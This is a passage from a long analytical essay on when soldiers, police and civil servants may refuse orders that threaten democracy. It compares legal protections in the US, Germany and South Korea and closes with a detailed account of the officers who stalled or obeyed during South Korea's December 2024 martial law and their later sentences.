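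*Americans Should Not Tolerate an Unruly Military Elite*, published in The American Mind, a magazine of the conservative Claremont Institute, accuses officers in partisan terms of applying their oath selectively. It argues that they find their duty to the Constitution "ironclad" under a president who wants to disrupt the defence establishment but forget it when ordered into another long war. It also holds that officers keep their oath by obeying the lawful orders of their superiors and, ultimately, of the President. On that reading the oath adds almost nothing to the chain of command, but the accusation of selectivity is serious, and surveys of cadets provide evidence for it.

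In *The Process Is Working* (2021), Kori Schake, who runs foreign and defence policy studies at the American Enterprise Institute, rejected Brooks, Golby and Urben's bleak assessment, but she does not favour refusal. She thinks Congress and the courts should respond to lawful orders that corrode democracy by making them unlawful. In a constitutional crisis, she wants the military to do nothing, and calls "inertness" its proper role.

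Advice to do nothing is good when two politicians both claim the presidency and each wants the army's help. But if the lawful president orders troops to close the legislature, troops who do nothing are disobeying him. And if some officers attempt a coup, they need all the other officers to do nothing.

There are better replies to the objection. Refusing to use force is very different from using it, and an army that only withholds its services can't govern anybody. A norm of refusing only unlawful force at home would give generals no excuse to obstruct a foreign policy they dislike. Braver's demand that officers refuse openly also helps, because an officer who slow-walks a policy relies on nobody noticing. But his rule also forbids feigning illness or blaming a traffic jam, which are much safer for the officer than open refusal.

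Obedience doesn't reliably prevent coups. By 1979 the United States had spent 18 years training Liberia's army, teaching it to respect human rights and to obey civilian leaders. When President William Tolbert told soldiers to fire on crowds protesting the price of rice, they obeyed. Their anger at the order contributed to the coup that killed him the following year.

In *The Soldier in the Illiberal State is a Professional Dead End*, Carrie Lee (2025), who studies relations between soldiers and politicians, argues that officers owe civilians obedience because of the Constitution, so a president who dismantles it destroys the source of his own authority over them. She was answering Peter Mitchell, a former West Point instructor, who had asked in War on the Rocks what officers should do if America became "post-liberal". Lee replies that officers won't suddenly find themselves in such a country,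 because they will have helped to build it or to prevent it.

Even so, Lee would reserve disobedience for unlawful orders, not lawful ones that are undemocratic. The profession's rules give no clear answer when an order is lawful but undemocratic, because they require members both to obey all lawful orders and to defend the Constitution. For these cases, she suggests that senior officers decide in advance what they would never do, tell people who will hold them to it, and consider resigning in public. Feaver once called resignation in protest "a cure worse than the disease", and research suggests it barely changes public opinion. Lee thinks it could still expose what a secretive government is doing and send a signal to the rest of the force.

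In the summer of 1938 Ludwig Beck, the chief of the German army's general staff, tried to get the senior generals to resign together to stop Hitler's planned attack on Czechoslovakia. They refused, so he resigned alone and agreed to keep it secret for weeks. Hitler appointed a replacement. Other officers can't be influenced by a resignation they don't hear about, which supports Lee's case for making it public. But even a public resignation leaves the post open to someone more willing to obey.

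In *The Burden That Should Not Be Theirs* (2026), Rachel VanLandingham, a retired Air Force lawyer, objects to putting soldiers in this position. She wrote it days after the United States went to war with Iran without a vote in Congress. She considers the war unconstitutional but says troops had no legal duty to refuse to fight it. The duty covers orders to commit crimes, and bombing an enemy barracks isn't a crime merely because Congress didn't authorise the war. Courts have been unsympathetic to soldiers who tried to refuse. In 2016 a federal court told an Army captain that he had no right, "let alone a duty", to disobey orders because he doubted that Congress had approved a campaign.

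The same gap would exist in a power grab, where most of the orders, such as to guard a building or close a road, aren't crimes either. VanLandingham blames Congress for letting presidents take over its war powers and then hoping that the ranks will say no. If somebody in uniform must resist, she thinks it should be the most senior officers, because they deal directly with civilian leaders, understand the constitutional question, have time to protest during planning, and risk less. Admiral Alvin Holsey reportedly retired in 2025 over the boat strikes in the Caribbean.

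A practical weakness of the argument is that a president knows the senior officers by name. According to IBTimes UK, Hegseth has removed more than two dozen generals and admirals since taking office.

### What West Point cadets believe

Academies have to instil professional norms if those norms are to restrain anyone. Risa Brooks, Michael Robinson and Heidi Urben surveyed about 1,470 second- and third-year cadets at West Point, the Army's academy, between December 2019 and January 2020. Their sample was large and representative, which is rare in research on soldiers' politics.

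West Point's teaching on civil-military norms had evidently worked on some points. Military Times' *First survey of West Point cadets' attitudes about civil-military relations raises concerns* (2020) reported that only 13 percent of the cadets surveyed thought service members should discuss politics on social media, and 11 percent would hold civilian policymakers responsible for winning or losing wars. But 28 percent said they would not resist civilian orders that threaten the country's democratic traditions.

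Eugene Fidell, a military lawyer who co-founded the Orders Project, called that question vague, and he has a point, since a cadet who has just learned that soldiers stay out of politics might take "resist" to mean a mutiny. But in *Following Orders or Following the Oath*, Brooks, Robinson and Urben (2024) also used a list experiment, a method for getting honest answers to awkward questions. Everyone sees a list of statements and says only how many they agree with. Half of them see one extra, sensitive statement, and the difference between the two groups' averages gives the share who agree with it. When cadets could hide their answers this way, many supported following civilian orders even when those orders were at odds with democratic traditions.

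The cadets' politics affected their answers. Of the cadets, 57 percent were Republicans and 24 percent Democrats, and the president at the time was a Republican. In *What Makes a Military Professional*, Brooks, Robinson and Urben (2022) classified about a quarter of them as following professional norms when convenient but dropping them when they clashed with party loyalties. Party loyalty also seems to affect American civilians' views. In a 2013 survey, under Obama, Democrats wanted civilians to prevail over generals, while Republicans wanted deference to the military. Under Trump, Democrats came to want the military to act as a check on the president.

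This is a problem for anyone relying on a shared oath. If officers read the oath through their party, the president's supporters will find his order constitutional and his opponents will be appalled by it. Each side will expect the other to do the opposite, so when the order comes, officers will lack the common knowledge that the oath ceremony was supposed to create.

The survey can't show that West Point caused any of these attitudes, because the cadets took it only once. Jim Golby, who taught there, suspects that the minority who put orders first already did so when they arrived. Urben says that officers aren't taught these norms any more thoroughly later in their Army careers, so attitudes the academy fails to change will probably last. The Air Force Academy requires a paper on civil-military relations, but War on the Rocks' *Renewing Democracy Through Oath Education at the Air Force Academy*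 argues that a few lessons in one course don't adequately prepare officers for hard decisions.

Recruits' room-mates may influence them as much as their instructors do. PsyPost's *Anti-democratic attitudes are highly contagious, new psychology study finds* describes an experiment in which an army assigned recruits to rooms at random. By the end of training camp, their views on strongman rule had moved towards their room-mates' average, whether that meant more support or less. Telling people what their peers think can shift their views too. The researchers measured attitudes to strong leaders, not willingness to disobey them, but the finding suggests that an academy could do some good just by telling recruits that most of them support democracy.

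### Police loyalties

Police officers also take oaths, and in some countries their position gives them more independence than soldiers have. A British constable promises to serve the King with fairness and impartiality and to uphold fundamental human rights. The power to arrest belongs to the constable personally. In a Northern Ireland case in the 1990s, the House of Lords held that an officer needs her own reasonable grounds for suspecting someone, and that a superior's instruction alone isn't enough. A constable can therefore refuse an order to arrest someone on the ground that she doesn't suspect him of anything.

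American police officers swear to uphold the federal constitution and usually their state's as well. Some elected sheriffs take this much further. The Constitutional Sheriffs and Peace Officers Association, which the former Arizona sheriff Richard Mack founded, teaches that a sheriff may block any law he considers unconstitutional, including federal law. Courts don't accept this, but it shows how easily a police force could pick and choose what to obey, as critics fear generals would.

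On an ordinary shift, officers' loyalty to each other probably matters more than any oath. They work in pairs, depend on colleagues for backup, and often feel that the public is against them. In a national survey of 925 American officers in the late 1990s, David Weisburd and colleagues found that 52 percent thought it not unusual for police to ignore colleagues' misconduct, and 61 percent said that officers don't always report even serious crimes involving abuse of authority. This loyalty could help a whole shift refuse an unlawful order together if its sergeant refuses first. But an officer who refuses alone, and reports those who went ahead, still has to rely on the same colleagues for backup the next night.

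## Protection and procedures for those who object

The law can stop a force from punishing an officer who reports her colleagues, though it can't make them forgive her. Immunity for refusing means that disobeying certain orders isn't an offence. A channel for contesting an order lets her challenge it before anyone carries it out. Protection against reprisal helps her afterwards, for example if someone blocks her promotion because she reported the order.

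Countries combine these measures differently. American soldiers have fairly strong protection on paper for reporting an unlawful order, but no formal procedure requires a commander to answer their objection before the order goes ahead. German civil servants have a detailed procedure for contesting orders, but they usually end up carrying the order out. In the officer's formula, all of these measures work mainly through F, her loss if she refuses and the power grab fails.

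### Reporting an order in the American forces

Congress passed the Military Whistleblower Protection Act in 1988, now Section 1034 of Title 10 of the US Code. Service members may make almost any lawful communication to a member of Congress or to an inspector general, an official who investigates complaints inside a department. If they reasonably believe they have seen a breach of the law or an abuse of authority, they may also report it to their own chain of command or to military investigators, but the law does not list journalists as recipients.

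Reprisal means punishing somebody for such a report, or threatening to. It includes a bad evaluation, a blocked promotion, a transfer, duties that don't fit the member's rank, and an investigation that a superior starts in retaliation. Since 2019 retaliation has also been a crime under the Uniform Code.

A service member who suffers a reprisal has a year to complain to an inspector general, who is supposed to report within 180 days. The service secretary then decides whether to order a remedy. The member can also apply to a board that corrects military records, but can't sue for damages. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2015 that investigations took 526 days on average. Investigators dismiss most complaints early. They uphold roughly one in ten of those they investigate fully, or a few percent of all complaints, going by the inspector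 general's half-yearly reports.

Some of the dismissed complaints are surely weak, but soldiers also have a harder test to meet than civilian federal employees. Once a civilian employee shows that a report contributed to their punishment, the agency has to produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted anyway.

Yevgeny Vindman, an Army lieutenant colonel and White House ethics lawyer, had to complain about people close to the president. In 2019 he and his twin brother Alexander raised concerns about Trump's phone call with Ukraine's president, which led to Trump's first impeachment. The White House removed both brothers in February 2020. In 2022 the Defense Department's inspector general concluded that officials had more likely than not retaliated against Yevgeny. The officials had left government by then, so none of them faced consequences. Yevgeny did become a colonel.

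The Act protects reporting but not refusing. If the captain from the election office sends her colonel's order to her congressman and then refuses to carry it out, the colonel may not punish her for the letter, but he can still charge her with disobedience. Her defense would have to be that the order was unlawful. Civilian employees have had more protection since 2017, when Congress barred agencies from punishing those who refuse an order that would require them to break a law, rule or regulation. That covers Border Patrol agents, for example, though the FBI has separate rules. So some civilian officers a president might send to a polling station are better protected if they refuse than the soldiers he might send with them.

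Shulkitas, writing in September 2026, treats Section 1034 as still in force, but the people who apply it have changed a good deal. In January 2025 Trump dismissed the Defense Department's inspector general along with more than a dozen others. A federal judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate them. Trump also dismissed the head of the office that protects civilian whistleblowers. In September 2025 Hegseth told an assembly of generals that he would put an end to frivolous and anonymous complaints, and he ordered the services to weed out weak ones faster. His March 2026 order to overhaul the military's legal offices may also matter, because military lawyers review reprisal findings. The inspector general's office still criticized Hegseth in December 2025, when it published a report on his use of the messaging app Signal.

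### Where protection for speech stops

On 1 July 2026 Air Force Major Jason Watson stood in uniform on the Capitol steps with a sign that read "Impeach. Convict. Remove." His protest was partly against the war with Iran, which Congress had not authorised. Police detained him. He was in custody again in August, after an interview in which he accused Trump of flagrantly violating the Constitution, according to CBS News' *U.S. airman faces charges under military justice system for criticizing Trump*.

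The Air Force then charged Watson with ten offences: three counts of contemptuous words about the president (Article 88), five of disobeying orders (Article 92) and two of conduct unbecoming an officer (Article 133), according to Winkie and Britzky in *Trump criticism leads to rare criminal charges for Air Force officer*. If convicted of contempt alone, he could lose his commission and pay and be imprisoned for up to a year, Stars and Stripes (2026) reported. Watson replied at a preliminary hearing that "discomfort is not contempt". His lawyers asked for a special court-martial, according to Stassis (2026) in *Air Force major who called for Trump’s impeachment requests special court-martial*. That lower court can neither dismiss nor imprison an officer.

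If Watson had made the same complaint about the war in a sober letter to a member of Congress, Section 1034 would very probably have covered it. But the letter would have reached only one office, while any officer with a television could see his protest. American law protects the kind of objection that other officers are least likely to hear about, even though, on Granovetter's account of thresholds, those officers are the ones whose behaviour could change.

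Ukrainian law has a similar bias. A soldier may refuse only an obviously criminal order, and must otherwise ask for clarification or report why he couldn't carry it out. Lawyers cited in Новини.LIVE's *Коли військовий може законно відмовитися від виконання наказу* explain that open defiance is a crime regardless of its consequences, whereas quietly failing to carry out an order is a crime only if the consequences are grave. That is understandable in an army at war, but it also encourages soldiers who disobey to do so without telling anyone.

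### Remonstration

German civil servants, including police officers, have a duty to contest orders they think are unlawful, known as *Remonstration*. An official is personally responsible for the lawfulness of what she does, so she must raise any doubts with her immediate superior at once. If he insists and she still has doubts, she must go to his superior. If that person also confirms the order, she must carry it out, but she is no longer responsible for it and can demand the confirmation in writing. She must still refuse if the act would violate human dignity or if she can see that it would be an offence.

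Suppose an interior ministry official receives an instruction to ban every opposition rally in the month before an election. She tells her head of section that the assembly law requires a specific danger for each ban. He insists, so she writes to the head of department, who signs a confirmation of the order. The process has taken three days, and two senior officials have put their names to a legal claim that a court may examine, but she must still type out the bans.

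The signatures are valuable because they assign responsibility to people who might have preferred to give the order by phone. But the rule also makes obeying easier. In the officer's formula, it lowers L, the penalty for having obeyed, and perhaps m as well, since she has done her duty by objecting and somebody else now carries the blame. A ruler could find it convenient to have officials who object in writing and then comply. The exception for crimes keeps the procedure from excusing everyone who objects and then obeys, but it protects best against orders that an official would recognise as criminal anyway.

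The procedure is also shorter in more urgent situations. A federal officer whose superior orders her to use force has to voice doubts only to the person giving the order, as far as circumstances allow. Federal law omits the usual second step of going to a higher superior. Soldiers have a separate complaints procedure, but they can file a complaint only after a night has passed, so that tempers can cool, and filing it doesn't suspend the order. By then, a ruler's troops could already occupy the parliament. Before he can complain, the soldier can rely only on Section 11 of the Soldiers Act, which sets out the orders he may ignore and those he must refuse.

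### Major Pfaff's software

In April 2003, a few weeks after the invasion of Iraq, Major Florian Pfaff of the German army stopped working on a software project. He had asked whether the software might support the war, and his superiors couldn't rule it out. Germany had stayed out of the war but let American forces use its airspace and the bases on its soil. A military court demoted Pfaff to captain, but the Federal Administrative Court acquitted him in June 2005, and he kept his rank of major.

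The judges began with the Soldiers Act, which requires soldiers to carry out orders "conscientiously". They took this to mean that soldiers must think about the orders they obey, and rejected the idea of unconditional obedience. An order doesn't bind a soldier if it would be unreasonable to expect him to follow it, and the constitution's guarantee of freedom of conscience helps to decide when this applies. The guarantee also protects soldiers who don't object to military service as such. The soldier has to show that his decision is a serious moral one that he experiences as binding, and the court questioned Pfaff at length about this. The judges had grave doubts about the legality of the war and of Germany's help with it, but the acquittal didn't depend on a finding of illegality. They acquitted Pfaff because the doubts were serious and his conscience was genuine.

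Pfaff's refusal was a case of selective objection, meaning the refusal of a particular war or task by someone who accepts military service in general. Most countries that have faced the question reject it:

- In the United States, the Supreme Court held in *Gillette v. United States* (1971) that an objector must oppose all wars. It worried, among other things, that officials couldn't judge objections to particular wars fairly.
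- Israel's Supreme Court in 2002 turned down reservists who refused to serve in the occupied territories. It thought selective objection harder to tell apart from political disagreement than pacifism is, and feared for the army's cohesion.
- A British court-martial in 2006 sentenced Malcolm Kendall-Smith, an air force doctor who refused to go to Iraq, to eight months in prison.
- Australia has allowed conscripts to object to a particular war since 1992, but it has no conscripts, and the rule doesn't apply to volunteers.

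The Israeli worry is reasonable, and it applies to more than left-wing reservists. A court that protects a major who refuses to help with a war may also have to protect a lieutenant whose conscience forbids him to evacuate a settlement or defend a government he believes stole an election. The judges in Pfaff's case dealt with this by testing how serious his conscientious objection was, without asking whether it was politically right.

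In a power grab, the ruling would help a soldier who isn't sure whether an order is lawful. A soldier at the door of parliament who suspects that the order is unconstitutional but can't prove it would have some chance in court, even if a judge later found the order lawful. American law doesn't give him that chance. But the protection came two years after Pfaff's refusal, and he retired without another promotion. He also worked at a desk, where the army could replace him much more easily than it could replace a company in the middle of an operation.

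### South Korea's attempt to write it down

After President Yoon Suk Yeol sent troops to parliament in December 2024, lawmakers set out to change Article 25 of the Framework Act on Military Status and Service, which obliges soldiers to obey their superiors' official orders and mentions no exception. The Asia Business Daily's *Min Hyungbae* describes the first bills, which came within ten weeks. *South Korea pushes for soldiers, civil servants to have right to refuse* (Hwang, 2025) covers the later bill that the ministry supported, and The Korea Herald reports how the ministry backed away from it in 2026.

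| Date | Who proposed it | What soldiers could do |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Min Hyung-bae, Democratic Party | Refuse illegal or unjust instructions, with a duty to report them |
| September 2025 | Ten ruling-bloc lawmakers, among them the defence minister, Ahn Gyu-back | Refuse clearly unlawful orders without harm to their careers |
| February 2026 | Defence ministry | Raise an objection when the legality of an order is in dispute |
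| June 2026 | Defence ministry | Object first, so that someone can assess the order, then refuse in specific cases |

Min wanted to punish superiors who give orders that are clearly illegal, violate human dignity or serve only private purposes. Two of those categories closely resemble Section 11 of Germany's Soldiers Act. Article 24 of the September bill would require commanders to give orders that comply with the constitution, and Article 36 would forbid orders that exceed their authority.

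In November 2025 the ministry backed wording under which soldiers must obey "legitimate" orders and may refuse "clearly illegal" ones. An order to guard a ballot warehouse for a president who has lost an election may be neither legitimate nor clearly illegal, so the wording could be read to mean either that a soldier has no duty to obey it or that she has no right to refuse it.

The government proposed more generous terms for civil servants on the same day. The National Public Service Act has required them to obey their superiors' official orders since 1949. The change to Article 57 would delete the word "obey" and have them work under their superiors' "guidance and supervision". They could refuse an instruction if they had reasonable grounds to believe it unlawful, and their agency could not discipline them or deny them promotion for it. A parallel bill covered local government. A civil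 servant who made a reasonable mistake about whether an instruction was lawful would be protected, while a soldier would be protected only if the order was clearly unlawful. Most South Korean police officers are national public officials, so the civil service standard would presumably apply to them, although they are far more likely than most other civil servants to be ordered to break up a crowd.

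Yoo Yong-won of the conservative People Power Party led the case against the soldiers' bill. He argued in The Asia Business Daily's *Yoo Yongwon Warns Amendment Allowing Soldiers to Refuse Illegal Orders Could Undermine* that obedience in war has to be immediate, because a one-second delay can cost lives and a subordinate who stops to ask whether an order is legitimate disrupts the command. He thought the term "illegal order" was too vague for privates to apply, and said that in the American forces, courts decide afterwards whether an order was legal. He would rather punish commanders who give illegal orders and audit them more strictly.

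Yoo is right about combat, and he had reason to complain that the ministry's text was vague. But his remedy works badly against a power grab, because a commander who expects to win doesn't expect to stand trial. He is also only partly right about the American forces, where courts do decide afterwards but soldiers must still refuse a manifestly unlawful order on the spot. The orders that worried the bill's supporters weren't given under fire, and soldiers travelling to parliament by helicopter or bus have time to think.

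The ministry seems to have taken both sides seriously. In its model of June 2026, a soldier would raise an objection, someone would assess the order, and the soldier could refuse it only in certain cases. The ministry was considering whether to list those cases, including orders connected with an illegal declaration of martial law. A list would answer Yoo's complaint fairly well, since it would not affect battlefield orders. The weak point is that the ministry was thinking of setting out the procedure in a presidential decree, which a president planning unlawful martial law could rewrite shortly beforehand.

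By December 2026 none of this had become law for soldiers. In May parliament had passed an easier amendment to the same Act, which makes teaching troops about the constitution compulsory, according to 아시아투데이's *군 장병들, 비상계엄 등 상황서 위법명령 식별력 강화된다*. *장성 120명 모아 '헌법 교육'…계엄 2년, 아직 아물지 않은 軍* (오, 2026) reports that the ministry gathered 120 generals for a lesson on the constitution just before the second anniversary of martial law. But HeadTopics' digest of press coverage, *계엄법 개정 무산과 군인 항고 행진, 한국의 내란 청산은 여전히 미완*, lists the right to refuse and the objection procedure among the reforms still missing. Ahn, who had put his name to the bill, was replaced by a retired general in September.

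The defence reporter Cho Hee-hyung gives a slightly different picture in 오마이뉴스's *국방부 출입 기자의 한숨 "계엄 2년 지났는데, 군인들은 아직도*. Experts told her that the law recognises a right not to follow unlawful orders but doesn't protect those who use it. The two accounts probably differ over whether the existing ban on unlawful orders and the related court rulings amount to such a right. Cho also raises a problem that no clause about promotions would solve. Soldiers who took part in martial law and soldiers who resisted it are back in the same units, and some resisters may end up serving under participants.

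F can stay high even after a power grab has failed, as one colonel's case shows. On the night of martial law he objected to an order to secure a computer room and delayed carrying it out. The ministry later suspended him for two months for his involvement. He sued, and in September 2026 a Seoul court cancelled the suspension, the first such win for any of the disciplined officers, according to 서울신문's *법원, ‘계엄 소극 대응’ 방첩사 대령 징계 취소* (2026). His punishment came from the government that replaced the plotters, and it took him 21 months to clear his name. Some commanders received heavy sentences, but six weeks after his win a trial court acquitted eight senior officers who had obeyed. 박's *위헌적인 명령이라도 일단 따르고 몰랐다고 하면 된다?* attacks that verdict for rewarding ignorance. An officer watching these cases could reasonably conclude that half-refusing is no safer than obeying.

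### Putting the doubt in writing

The colonel's difficulty was partly that he could not easily prove his reluctance, since a man who obeys reluctantly looks much like one who obeys willingly. Shulkitas's "deliberative friction" would have given him a written record. Shulkitas defines it as a professional duty to raise a credible constitutional concern under the officer's own name, in a form that remains on record if the order goes ahead. The officer writes to her commander and copies in an inspector general. The commander still decides, and if he confirms the order, she carries it out.

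Shulkitas designed this for lawful orders that seem to damage the constitution. He defines such damage as using lawful powers to disable another institution, or to turn loyalty to an office into loyalty to a person. Losing an ordinary fight between president and Congress doesn't count. He also takes into account that one officer sees very little. A major who has to draw up a guard rota for a state election office knows only about the rota. An inspector general with thirty memos from thirty states can see a pattern that none of the thirty majors could have proved.

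| | Right to refuse | Deliberative friction |
|---|---|---|
| Orders it applies to | Clearly unlawful | Lawful, but apparently harmful to the constitution |
| Who decides | The soldier, until a court reviews it | The commander |
| What happens to the order | She doesn't carry it out | She carries it out |
| If she has misjudged it | She may have committed an offence | Her memo sits in a file |

Many more officers could risk writing a memo than refusing an order, because a mistake has such minor consequences. Making the memo a duty also helps, because an officer can tell an irritated commander that she is required to write it. Generals would find it harder to disguise obstruction as ordinary delay, since every memo is signed and work continues in the meantime.

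The weakness of a memo is that it doesn't stop the order from being carried out. If all ten commanders in the earlier model filed excellent memos and then moved their units, the ruler would still have the seven he needs, plus three more. Writing a memo might even make it easier to go along, for the same reason that *Remonstration* might, though nobody appears to have tested this. Other officers also can't learn that anyone has doubts from a memo kept in an inspector general's safe. Shulkitas wants commanders to have to answer each concern, inspectors general to keep it on file, and Congress to oversee the process. That oversight would help only if Congress looked at the memos before the crisis.

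Since August 2025, South Korea's defence minister and service chiefs have had to put any directions to military prosecutors about particular cases in a signed document that states their purpose, content and reasons, and the ministry plans to extend the rule to the military police (오, 2026, *국방부 "군사경찰 수사 지휘도 서면으로"…군 수사 투명성 강화*). If a similar rule covered any order that deploys troops inside the country, a captain would not have to demand a document, because an order without one would be visibly irregular. Under such a rule, the curfew change that Colonel Shadmi made by word of mouth before the Kafr Qasim massacre would have stood out as irregular.

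### Somebody to call

The judge advocate on an American commander's staff represents the command, not a soldier who doubts an order. Each service also has defence lawyers who represent individual members and sit outside the unit's chain of command. Outside the military, the Orders Project puts service members in touch with lawyers who know the law on unlawful orders. In late 2025 it was hearing from staff officers worried about the strikes on alleged drug boats. The GI Rights Hotline, a network of non-profit groups that dates from the 1990s, offers free counselling on discharge, conscientious objection and absence without leave.

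A hotline best serves callers like those officers, who help plan operations weeks ahead. They have time, some legal knowledge and a specific document to worry about. A private on a truck has none of these, and his sergeant may have collected the phones. Callers also can't read a classified order to a civilian volunteer. Conversations with a counsellor who isn't working for a lawyer may not be privileged, so a court-martial could ask about them.

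Hotlines have the unusual advantage of taking calls from many units at once. If two hundred people called in one evening about the same order, the staff would know that many others had doubts, which each caller badly needs to know. Lawyers have to keep each caller's identity and story confidential, but stating only that calls about the deployment had risen fortyfold would probably identify nobody, and it would let the next caller know that she wasn't the only one with doubts.

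### When the protectors are under attack

How useful it is to object through superiors depends on who first gave the unlawful order. If a colonel is acting on his own, a captain's best option is to report the order to the colonel's general, who may end the matter within the hour. If the order comes from the president, the objection moves up towards the person who wants the order carried out, and everyone on the way learns the objector's name. Even then, a dozen captains who insist on written confirmation might delay an operation that has to finish before parliament can vote.

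Inspectors general have a similar problem, since they work inside the executive and the president can dismiss them, as Trump did. A collection of signed memos about constitutional concerns would give their successors a list of officers to move out of their posts. A legislature is harder to shut off as a channel for objections. Any of the 535 members of Congress may receive a protected letter and can read an order aloud on live television, and the president can't dismiss them. Sending one of them a copy would make Shulkitas's memo more robust, although officers might then write fewer memos. Germany's parliamentary commissioner for the armed forces is outside the ministry for much the same reason.

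These channels are useful mostly in the slow part of an executive takeover, when the courts and the legislature still function and no one has yet given the order to clear a building. Once that order comes, immunity for refusing is probably the most useful protection, because it doesn't depend on any office being open. A soldier can rely on a statute she read about in training, and because everybody else read about it too, it may raise her estimate of how many will refuse. A short list of forbidden orders, such as blocking legislators from their chamber, would work better here than a general phrase about legality. The list should be in a statute rather than a decree, though a leader with a large enough majority could repeal the statute too, and a careful leader would look for orders that aren't on the list.

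Even a good statute protects an officer who refuses an unlawful order only if the power grab fails and a court survives to apply the law. An officer who expects the power grab to fail has good reason to record her refusal immediately, but one who expects it to succeed will see that record as evidence against her.

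## South Korea, December 2024: soldiers ordered against their own parliament

On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korean officers had about two and a half hours to decide whether to help their president stop parliament from voting. No statute gave them a right to refuse, and the law on military service simply required them to obey.

The opposition controlled the National Assembly when President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on live television at 10.27 p.m., citing threats from pro-North Korean and anti-state forces. South Korea's constitution allows martial law only in a war or a comparable emergency, and requires the president to lift it if a majority of all Assembly members demand it. The Assembly has 300 seats, so the demand needed 151 votes. To block it, Yoon had to keep at least 150 members from voting.

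### From the speech to the vote

Within minutes of the speech, officers of the Defence Intelligence Command entered the National Election Commission's offices in Gwacheon, south of Seoul. Yoon suspected election fraud and wanted data from the commission's servers. The officers took the night staff's phones, and other agents stood by to arrest commission employees.

Police closed the Assembly's gates, reopened them for a while to people with passes, and at 11.37 p.m. closed them to everyone, including members. By then General Park An-su, the army chief of staff and Yoon's martial law commander, had issued a proclamation banning all political activity, including the Assembly's. Members climbed the fence. The opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung, streamed his own climb and asked the public to come.

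Shortly before midnight, helicopters landed the 707th Special Missions Group, an elite counter-terrorism unit, in the grounds of parliament. Its soldiers broke windows to get into the main building, where staff had piled furniture against the doors. Troops from the 1st Special Forces Brigade and the Capital Defence Command came by road. The Defence Counterintelligence Command, which handles security inside the forces, sent 49 investigators to arrest politicians from a list of 14 people. Prosecutors later counted about 1,600 soldiers and 3,100 police officers across all the sites.

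Just before 1.02 a.m. all 190 members present voted to lift martial law. If the police and troops had kept out 40 more members, the vote would have failed. The soldiers politely told staff that they had no confirmation of the vote and had to wait for orders (Park 2026, *2 years later, Assembly security officer recounts holding off martial law troops*). They left soon afterwards, and Yoon lifted martial law at a cabinet meeting at 4.30 a.m. The investigators hadn't arrested anyone on the list.

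### Officers who stalled

Colonel Kim Moon-sang, operations chief of the Capital Defence Command, caused the first delay. He controlled entry to the no-fly zone over central Seoul and refused the helicopters entry three times because nobody would tell him what they were for. This held up the 707th for about 42 minutes.

Colonel Cho Sung-hyun led the Capital Defence Command's 1st Security Group. He testified that his commander, Lieutenant General Lee Jin-woo, ordered him to enter the Assembly and bring out its members. Cho told Lee that his unit couldn't do this alone, and he told the troops following him not to cross the Seogang Bridge, on the way to the Assembly. When Yoon's lawyers attacked this account at the Constitutional Court, Cho answered that he was no hero but couldn't lie, because his subordinates knew everything.

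Lieutenant Colonel Kim Hyung-ki, who commanded a battalion of the 1st Special Forces Brigade, got an order to drag members of parliament out and didn't pass it on. At Yoon's criminal trial he said he was loyal to the organisation and not to a person, echoing a line that had made Yoon famous as a prosecutor. He said the organisation had given him the job of protecting the country and its people. He added that if anybody had to be punished for disobedience, it should be him, because his men had done nothing.

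At the Counterintelligence Command, one senior officer testified that all seven legal officers he consulted had strongly opposed seizing the election commission's servers. The teams on their way there were told to wait at a distance. This is the best evidence from that night that a formal measure already in place, access to legal officers, was useful. The lawyers worked in the same building, and those given the order had time to ask them.

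Ordinary soldiers held back too. Park You-soo, an Assembly security officer, wrestled two of the 707th's men to the floor and lay there with his arms around them. He could tell from the way they moved that they were highly trained but weren't using their full strength.

Accounts like Cho's and Kim Hyung-ki's call for some caution, because officers gave them after the attempt had failed, when everyone had a reason to remember hesitating. But the helicopters' late arrival doesn't depend on anyone's memory of their motives, and Park had no obvious reason to flatter the men he was fighting. The refusals also came from lower ranks than Hertling and VanLandingham would hope. The generals sent the troops out, and colonels and lieutenant colonels did most of the stalling.

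### Who obeyed

The police at the gates obeyed more reliably than the soldiers did. They sealed the Assembly completely after checking the proclamation, as 최 (2026), in *'계엄軍 지휘부' 모두 실형...1심 "여인형 18년·이진우 15년*, reported from the commanders' trial. They had a document from an official with a real title, and guarding a gate is ordinary police work. But the constitution lets a president under martial law restrict the government and the courts and doesn't mention the Assembly, so an officer who knew that clause could have seen that the ban on the Assembly's activities was unlawful. Police left much of the fence thinly guarded, though, and nobody has established whether they were short of officers or reluctant to enforce the order.

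The police chief, Cho Ji-ho, said afterwards that Yoon had phoned him repeatedly to demand the arrest of members of parliament and that he had ignored the calls. The court still sentenced Cho to 12 years in prison for his part in the blockade.

The 707th's commander, Colonel Kim Hyun-tae, led the break-in at parliament himself, and his men switched off power in the building. Brigadier General Lee Sang-hyun of the 1st Special Forces Brigade told subordinates to pull members of parliament out even if they had to break down the doors. On 27 August 2026 a Seoul court sentenced Kim to 12 years and Lee to 10. The judges said the convicted officers had ignored soldiers who asked whether the mission was legal, and had blindly followed their superiors (김, 2026, *‘내란 가담’ 군 전직 간부에 중형… ‘국회 봉쇄’ 김현태 前 707단장 징역 12년 선고*).

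Six days after the declaration, Kim called his men victims whom the defence minister had used, but after the ministry dismissed him he said that martial law had been justified, and in 2026 he ran for parliament, according to OhmyNews' *김현태 전 707단장, 징역 12년에 법정 구속*. His first statement suggests that he regretted obeying, but his later support for martial law suggests that some of those who obeyed may simply have agreed with the president.

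### The sentences

On 21 September 2026 another Seoul court sentenced the five most senior commanders.

| Commander | Post | Prosecutors sought | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yeo In-hyung | Defence Counterintelligence Command | 30 years | 18 years |
| Lee Jin-woo | Capital Defence Command | 30 years | 15 years |
| Moon Sang-ho | Defence Intelligence Command | 20 years | 12 years |
| Park An-su | Army chief of staff, martial law commander | 25 years | 10 years |
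| Kwak Jong-keun | Army Special Warfare Command | 20 years | 9 years |

Yeo had discussed the plan with Yoon and the defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, several times beforehand, and his phone notes matched much of what happened. The day before, Lee had written a memo about sealing the Assembly with a counter-terrorism unit. On the night, Yoon told him to have members carried out of the chamber one by one, and Lee passed on an order to that effect. The court gave him some credit for sending his men unarmed.

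Park's case is the closest to the problem an ordinary officer would face. The court found no proof that he had joined the planning, and he had forbidden the special forces to use tasers and blank rounds. He argued that the minister had threatened commanders with charges of insubordination. The judges replied that he knew there was no emergency comparable to war and that he could have raised objections with the president (이, 2026, *‘계엄 가담’ 軍지휘부 중형… 여인형 18년·이진우 15년 선고*). They found that he had made no serious effort to avoid taking part.

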